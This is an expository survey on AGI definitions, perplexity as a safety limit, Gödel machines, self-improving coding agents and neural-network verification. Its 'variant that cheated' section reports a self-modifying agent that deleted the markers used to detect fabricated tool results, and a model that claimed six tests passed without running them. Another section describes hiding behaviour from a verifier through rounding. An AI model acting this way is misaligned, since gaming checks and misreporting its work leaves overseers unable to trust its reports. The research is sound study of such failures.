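The proof uses Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops on x. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. For any P and x, one could write a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list with heapsort. The new program sorts correctly if P stops on x, and never starts sorting if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore decide whether P stops on x, for every P and x, which Turing showed is impossible.

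Rice's theorem rules out any single method that gives the right verdict on all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program, such as heapsort, is correct. Programmers who want a guarantee also write code that they can explain, and write the proof along with it, instead of starting with an arbitrary program. A proof assistant accepts only correct proofs, so it never approves a faulty program, but it rejects some correct programs for which nobody has found a proof.

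If someone defined general intelligence as a property of what a program computes, no checker could correctly tell for every program whether it was intelligent. It might still be possible to prove that a particular design was.

### Whether general intelligence needs a distribution of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) combines both kinds of limit to argue that claims about general intelligence are often undefined rather than false. He holds that such a claim must name a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. Without these, he argues, saying "this system is an AGI" is like saying that a town is 40 kilometres away without saying from where.

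He applies this to several common definitions. "Human-level" intelligence does not specify which people, tasks or resources, and human abilities are themselves adapted to a narrow range of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" either includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program stops, or needs a restriction, which then becomes the real content of the definition. Leike and Hutter's results support his argument. The reference machine amounts to a distribution over environments, so two people who use Υ with different machines can disagree about which agent is more intelligent without either being wrong.

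But he goes too far in requiring a distribution for every claim. The proof about heapsort covers every input in a stated family, so it doesn't matter how likely each one is. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities holds however those abilities are weighted. And the sample-size guarantee for learners holds for any distribution, provided training examples and later ones both come from it. A claim about general intelligence needs a stated family of tasks, but it needs a distribution over them only if it concerns an average.

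Majumdar also argues that general intelligence is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take it away. How far this is true depends on what counts as small. Suppose an AGI must succeed on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on 97%. If 1% of the tasks are replaced with ones the system always fails, it still succeeds on at least 96%. Replacing a given share of the tasks can't lower the success rate by more than that share, so a system with some margin above the threshold still counts as an AGI after small changes of this kind.

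A change can also be small because every task changes slightly. If a system fails whenever a question contains a spelling mistake, one mistake in each question could reduce its success rate from 97% to zero. Majumdar uses both measures of distance, and his warning is much more serious for the second. To address it, a developer could separately prove that small changes to a task don't affect the result.

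His last argument, based partly on Rice's theorem, is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (never approving a system that lacks the property) and completely (approving every system that has it). Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a system that checks proposed changes to itself, accepts those it can prove are good and rejects the rest, because such a system doesn't need to be complete. Proof assistants are also useful without being complete.

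The resource limits that Majumdar insists on also weaken the argument. If there are finitely many tasks and each run must end after a fixed number of steps, a computer could in principle settle the question by running every task. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the question would still be decidable. No one can run infinitely many tasks, but a large enough random sample can still estimate the success rate to any desired precision.

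### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI put forward a much simpler quantity, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of stating loss. If a model always gives the token that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

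Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a vast amount of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a code can use short symbols for likely tokens and long ones for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in four, for example, takes 2 bits. Hutter has offered prize money since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. No program can calculate the length of the best possible compression in general, which is called Kolmogorov complexity, but developers can measure a model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a chosen text.

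OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, soon endorsed the idea as part of a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data and raised two objections. Scores from different companies are hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. A longer token is usually harder to predict. Perplexity also measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 was little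 better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, though GPT-5.2 could do far more.

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that people can often tell which designs will work. Mowshowitz quotes his response to the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". As with GPT-4, loss was easier to forecast than particular abilities.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first drawback. The losses are OpenAI's, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

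| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss can indicate a minimum level of ability but not the maximum that a safety limit requires.

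The second drawback is that the number is easy to game. A developer facing a limit on loss would want its model to look worse, the opposite of the usual incentive on benchmarks. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

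Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss together with other measurements, so these objections apply mainly to using loss alone. Kaplan would add a measure of a model's capabilities after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His capability measure combines results from many benchmarks, so someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

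## Gödel machines, which judge self-improvement by proof or by benchmark

A program that redesigns itself needs some way to decide which changes to keep. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, makes the change first and then measures the result.

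### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs on an ordinary computer for a limited number of steps, T. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for changes to the machine's own code that it can prove are worthwhile. The machine may eventually replace both programs.

| Part | What it does | Example |
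|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Expresses the goal as a number | Expected total reward from now until step T |
| Hardware axioms | State how each instruction changes the computer's memory | A 64-bit counter goes up by one, unless it is at its limit or the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward axioms | State what counts as reward and what each action costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11 |
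| Environment axioms | State what the designer assumes about the world | The world follows some computable probability distribution |
| Proof searcher | Looks for a rewrite together with a proof that it is worthwhile | Gives short proof-writing programs more time than long ones |
| Switch | Starts the rewrite | A single bit, which stays at 0 until the machine has a proof |

The axiom about the counter includes the limit on the size of integers, which Bentley left out of his proof of binary search. Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the text of the machine's starting program. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text.

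The proof searcher builds each proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so no step can be invalid. The one exception to pure deduction is that the machine may read part of its own memory and add what it finds as a theorem, because, as Schmidhuber notes, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The search ends when the machine proves a *target theorem*, which has the form

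u(switch = 1 at time t) > u(switch = 0 at time t).

Here u is the utility function. The machine checks that time t has not passed, sets the switch to 1 and hands control to the new program. That program may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but a new utility function must be better according to the old one.

### What the optimality theorem covers

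Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The proof is short. Leaving the switch at 0 means continuing to search, so its utility already includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false.

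The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the current searcher would otherwise go on to do. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its starting program is any good. The axioms also need to be true as well as consistent, because consistent axioms that misdescribe a robot's motors can still lead to a proof that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that a machine that reasons by proof still has to assume probabilities for what the world will do, so its conclusions about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. The objection is weaker for changes inside the machine. A proof that a new subroutine gives the same output in half as many steps depends on axioms about the hardware, and engineers know far more about processors than about the world in general.

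### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its starting program begins with a very long calculation that earns nothing. A short proof can show that the machine should stop calculating and press the lever.

For harder cases, the searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share. A 100-bit program gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the time, so if it needs one second to write its proof, the machine may have to search for about 10³⁰ seconds, or more than 10²² years. Schmidhuber can still call the search optimal in big-O terms, because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could avoid this delay by proving that a faster searcher is better, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find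 that proof.

There are also good rewrites that the machine can never prove to be good. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms.

For modern AI, stating the theorem may be harder than proving it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. A new tool for running tests seems likely to help the agent, but a tool designed for one set-up may confuse it in another. Models such as Claude can now write millions of lines of proof, but proving that the tool helps would first require an exact description of the tasks the agent will meet and a way to reason about how its language model will respond to them.

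### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose a machine could replace itself with a new version that uses the same axioms and will later make its own changes, each backed by a proof. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the machine from justifying the replacement with the natural argument that whatever the new version proves is true, so its changes will be good.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains Löb's theorem in terms of trust. A proof system trusts itself about a statement X if it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true". The theorem is that a system that trusts itself about X can already prove X.

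1. Using Gödel's method, write a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then X".
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove what L says, and can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of X.
3. The system trusts itself about X, so X is true. The system has now proved "if L is provable, then X".
4. That sentence is L, so L is provable. By step 3, X follows.

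The argument works for any X, so a system that trusted itself about every statement could prove that 0 = 1. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the same reasoning produces contradictions in several standard logics of knowledge and belief once they allow sentences that refer to themselves.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that build other agents, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the aim as a chain of agents in which each can be sure that the next will keep similar goals.

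Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs no separate proof about later generations, because a proof of the target theorem already covers every further rewrite that follows from the first. This is true once the machine has the proof, but the proof may be hard to find because of Löb's theorem. The machine may be unable to approve even a faster proof searcher, since finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and it can't conclude that they are good merely because its successor will have proved it. It can still approve a new version whose behaviour it can work out directly, such as one that only presses a lever.

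One way around the obstacle is to use a stronger proof system to judge a weaker one. Adding to a proof system T the assumption that whatever T proves is true creates a stronger system, and a machine using that system can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation then reasons with a weaker system than its parent, so a machine that starts ten levels above T can approve only ten generations this way.

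*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, rather than approve all future ones in advance. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The paper also replaces the claim that a statement is provable with the weaker claim that the agent may assert it.

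A third possibility is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that make estimates from arguments and revise them when new arguments appear. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a program from trusting its own estimates. For example, ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it can prove that each finite group of its axioms has a consistency proof within ZFC. The program could treat this as evidence that all of ZFC is consistent, and revise its estimate if anyone found a contradiction.

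### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof but kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself. Their program is a coding agent, so improving its own code is the same kind of task as the programming problems they test it on. They assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at improving itself. The agent doesn't change its language model, only the code around it, including its tools, instructions and working procedure.

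The search starts from one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent write that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

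An agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent if it has a high score and few children. Under the formula Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that scores 40% and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 50% and has four children.

They ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages. They also tested versions with parts of the method removed.

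| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Have the starting agent write every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping old agents mattered because two ancestors of the best agent scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. Useful changes included a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a language model choose the best.

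Choosing the best of 81 agents contributes only about six bits to the design, by Yudkowsky's reckoning. The tests contribute more than that because records of failures also guide each change. But much of the design comes from the language models. Random changes would break most programs, whereas about 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code.

The scores in the table come from samples of each benchmark, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the sample, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

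Answers could also have leaked, because o1 had access to SWE-bench's hidden tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' code and found no sign that they had memorised solutions. The best SWE-bench agent also did well with a model and a benchmark that had not been used in its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot it scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's score. By contrast, the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% on that benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 1.2 points more than the starting agent.

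One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, compared with $5 on Polyglot, where the agents used a cheaper model.

### A variant that cheated

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the method a different goal, which was to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out a command and a result without running anything. The model sometimes did this when it had a very long record to read. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

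The scoring program relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever it used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

Variant 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried strategies such as deleting results that no tool had produced. Variant 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes from the starting agent. Despite an instruction to leave them alone, it had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, so the model could still invent results unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that cheating was more frequent when the functions were not hidden.

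A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the same score, removing the markers would count as an improvement, probably one that is easy to prove. The fault is in the specification, as it is with the image decoder that turns every picture black.

### Later versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but an agent that codes well isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between an agent's score and the best result among its descendants was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

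Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, therefore judge an agent by the combined test results of its family, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 50, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 50. A has the better individual score, but B is more likely to become a parent again because its family passes 57% of its tests, compared with 25% for A's. The family score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the family score's advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

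The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32 (53.3%) with the same language models. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231. A longer run on all 500 tasks raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be, on average, could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources, although the resources needed are a large part of the difficulty. It also does not show how accurate an estimate from a limited number of tests will be.

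A second weakness is that skill at a task may be unrelated to skill at rewriting code. An agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't become better at modifying itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite both the part of the program that does the task and the part that proposes changes. Its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0% to 71% on new papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the 63% achieved by an existing hand-built reviewer is a fairer comparison. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, but the difference between that and 71% was not statistically significant. The team says its results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

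A benchmark can also become too easy, and some tasks have no benchmark. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judges evolve along with the agents. One judge scores all the agents for a period. A challenger can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of cases, such as proofs that people have graded, and the system then discards all scores that depended on the old judge. In programming, the judge's code review supplements the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best agent solved 82.1% of new tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% when the judges stayed fixed. Without an evolved program, the model solved 68.8% at low effort but 83.0% at high effort.

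Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, improved the diagnosis of failures. They may show an agent two of its own attempts, or another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of one failed task. The best program raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9% with the same program.

Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons help in a simplified model, where an agent is a list of features that are each right or wrong. If the agent fails a task that needs five features, any of the five could be the cause. If it fails a second task for the same reason, the cause must be among the features that both tasks need. The proof assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from the comparison, and only experiments can show whether a real language model does.

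All these systems leave the language model unchanged. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of research as a search for better harnesses, the programs that surround a model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a related system, Live-SWE-agent, that improves its own tools while working on a problem.

### Proof and benchmark as filters

Schmidhuber wrote that if a machine has no provably good way to rewrite itself, people won't find one either. This is true of *provably* good rewrites, but people and programs often find good rewrites that nobody can prove are good, such as the editing tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine added. The Darwin Gödel Machine could make such changes because it used a benchmark instead of a proof. No system that requires proof has successfully improved itself to a comparable extent.

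The benchmark works because mistakes do little damage. Every test runs in a fresh, isolated environment, and the archive keeps the earlier agents in case a change goes wrong. Schmidhuber considered a harder case, a machine with a single life, which cannot try out a way of living and then start again. If a change can't be undone, testing it beforehand is useful only if the test conditions are close enough to the real ones.

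Using a benchmark also avoids Löb's obstacle, since no agent has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed outer program that the agents can't edit chooses the parents and scores the children. But a good score is weak evidence of what an agent's descendants will do, whereas a proof of a target theorem accounts for all of them.

Neither proofs nor benchmarks free a self-improving program from the basic limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a proof searcher and the code it rewrites are parts of one larger process, which an ordinary program with the same resources could simulate. Rewriting can make a program faster or better at its tasks, but it can't give the program a way to determine, for every other program, whether that program stops.

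A designer can combine the two filters by testing for general ability and requiring guarantees for a few critical parts. A simple comparison of the old and new code would have shown that variant 114 had removed the markers. But another variant might leave that code alone and delete the markers elsewhere, and ruling this out would require a proof about the whole program.

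## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Most of what a coding agent can do comes from its language model, which nobody wrote line by line. Someone who knows heapsort can explain why it compares an item with its larger child, and a proof can follow that explanation. Training produces only a long list of weights, with no such explanation. But a trained network is still a program that carries out a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple choices, so people can try to prove properties of it after training and before anyone relies on it.

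The best-studied examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft, the directions and speeds of both, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. It chooses among five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table.

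Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so some situations between the simulated ones always remain untested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a way to check every situation in a region at once.

### How Reluplex splits a network into linear pieces

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive (the ReLU is "on") and outputs 0 otherwise ("off"). The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so for any fixed choice of which ReLUs are on and which are off, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can then determine whether any input in the region produces an output that breaks a given limit.

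Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and two ReLUs. They describe its output as always equal to x, but their equations make it ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. The error doesn't affect their example because they use only inputs from 0 to 1, where |x| equals x. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2.

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output | Largest output |
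|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 0 or more | x | 0 | x | 2 |
| x is 0 or less | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

The limit holds in both cases, so it holds for every input in the range. A network with n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by calculating bounds. Over the whole range, ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. This bound is too weak to prove the limit of 2. But once the program assumes that x is 0 or more, ReLU(−x) must be 0, and the bound falls to 2. This single split settles both ReLUs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

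Reluplex also delays splitting. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property, and during the search it lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input determines. It corrects these mismatches one at a time and splits on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. If it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it has a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

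No method is likely to be fast on all networks. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning a puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The network's inputs represent true as 1 and false as 0. For each condition, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the number of the condition's three parts that are satisfied. The result is 1 if at least one part is satisfied and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results, and a few extra ReLUs keep its inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can reach the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such puzzles in polynomial time.

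### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

One property concerns an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead of the drone and flying towards it, with both travelling at more than 950 feet per second. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks, and Katz and colleagues proved that none of those 42 ever advises "clear of conflict" in this situation. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network, and needed about 1,240 splits each.

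| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft approaching head-on | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
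| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in a similar situation | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after "weak left", with a large height difference | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Never a strong turn when the height difference is large | 1 | No answer | |

The property about head-on approaches is weaker than it sounds. The two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and even good advice will come too late. Katz and colleagues also did not prove that following the networks' advice prevents collisions, which would require a model of how the aircraft move. They suggested combining their method with earlier work that had used such a model to analyse the table.

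The two false properties had different causes. One counterexample exposed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same kind of disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 networks, Katz and colleagues later decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. So the specification was wrong, as in Wayne's Dafny example.

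Solving time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change a network's advice. For one input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 did not change the advice took six seconds, but proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. Proving that small changes never matter, for any input, requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

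### The scale of verification in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly by a team at the University of Illinois. It calculates bounds as in the example above, but its bounds are tighter and it runs on graphics processors. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

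ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks but is no longer hard. In earlier editions, the best tools settled all 186 of its questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. Other benchmarks in 2026 included small vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 has more than 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has nearly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16.

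The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a property is to check, because the range of inputs it covers also matters. A typical property of an image classifier is that its answer for a given picture stays the same if each pixel changes only slightly. Over such a small range, most ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the tool has few to split into separate cases. A property that covers a wide range of distances and speeds can be harder to check, even for a tiny network.

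Competitors ask about single pictures because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. A proof for one picture doesn't cover the next one or show that the classifier's original answer was right. The picture already has a correct label, so a developer can check that answer by running the network once. The guarantee therefore combines a test with a proof. The correct behavior of the aircraft networks is easier to specify because their inputs are a few physical quantities.

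The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, so developers have a strong reason to make their tools cautious. But the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that breaks the property. If it can't, the organisers accept the other tool's result that the property holds. A false proof may go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample. A proof assistant such as Rocq would reject it, and Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal for Reluplex.

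### When rounding breaks a proof

Most of these tools reason about networks as if computers used exact real numbers. Computers in fact round nearly every result, much as 32-bit integers broke the exact arithmetic in Bentley's proof of binary search. Consider a unit that computes

ReLU(16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216).

In exact arithmetic, the unit outputs x for any positive x. The usual 32-bit format for fractions and large numbers keeps only 24 binary digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217. If x is 1 and the computer adds from left to right, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the unit outputs 0. If the computer subtracts the large numbers first, the unit outputs 1. A tool that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore correctly prove that the unit outputs 1 for this input, even though the unit could output 0 in use.

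In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with very large weights that concealed a second way of behaving. The verifier they tested classified the networks as safe because its rounding hid the second behavior. Ordinary training rarely produces such weights, but someone can put them in deliberately.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that ordinary image classifiers can also fail after a verifier has certified them. They adjusted pictures until the verifier could only just certify them, then found small changes within the certified range that altered the classifier's answer. Their pictures lay very close to the boundary between two answers, where a tiny numerical difference is enough to change the result.

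The proving tool, Reluplex, also rounds numbers. It uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, it measures its accumulated error and, if the error is above one part in a million, recalculates from the original equations. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

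A verification tool can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true value. The network also makes rounding errors when it runs, and these can be allowed for by proving that the right answer leads by a safe margin. If its score is always at least 0.01 higher than any other, and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, the lead can't fall below 0.008. The limit on rounding must also be proved for every order in which the processor might add the numbers.

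The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. They had previously accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another disproved the loosened version, and both answers would count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use the result to penalise a competitor that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because a borderline input may give a different result on other software.

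### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Verification tools usually analyze a network's arithmetic without identifying the method the network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights to work out that method. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used it to investigate whether understanding how a network works would shorten a proof.

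Researchers trained very small transformers, with a single layer, to pick the largest of several numbers. In the main case, a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. That accuracy was above 99%. This is one of Wayne's exceptions, where testing can show the absence of bugs. But lists of 20 numbers would give about 10³⁶ cases, too many to run.

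The weights showed that the model uses a simple method: it pays more attention to larger numbers and outputs the number that gets the most attention. A proof that this works must show that the smaller numbers can't affect the model enough to change its answer. Gross and colleagues showed that the smaller numbers interfere most in extreme lists, where they are mostly copies of one another. The proof then needs to cover only combinations of three values: the largest number, the last number in the list (where the model gives its answer) and the repeated number. There are 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000, and the count must also allow for the number of copies. As lists get longer, the work grows far more slowly than the number of possible lists.

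Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. They measured a proof's length by how much computing it took to check. The strategy with three values still guaranteed an accuracy of more than 90%. Shorter proofs relied on a simplified description of the weights and generally guaranteed lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those that more faithfully described how the model actually worked gave better guarantees.

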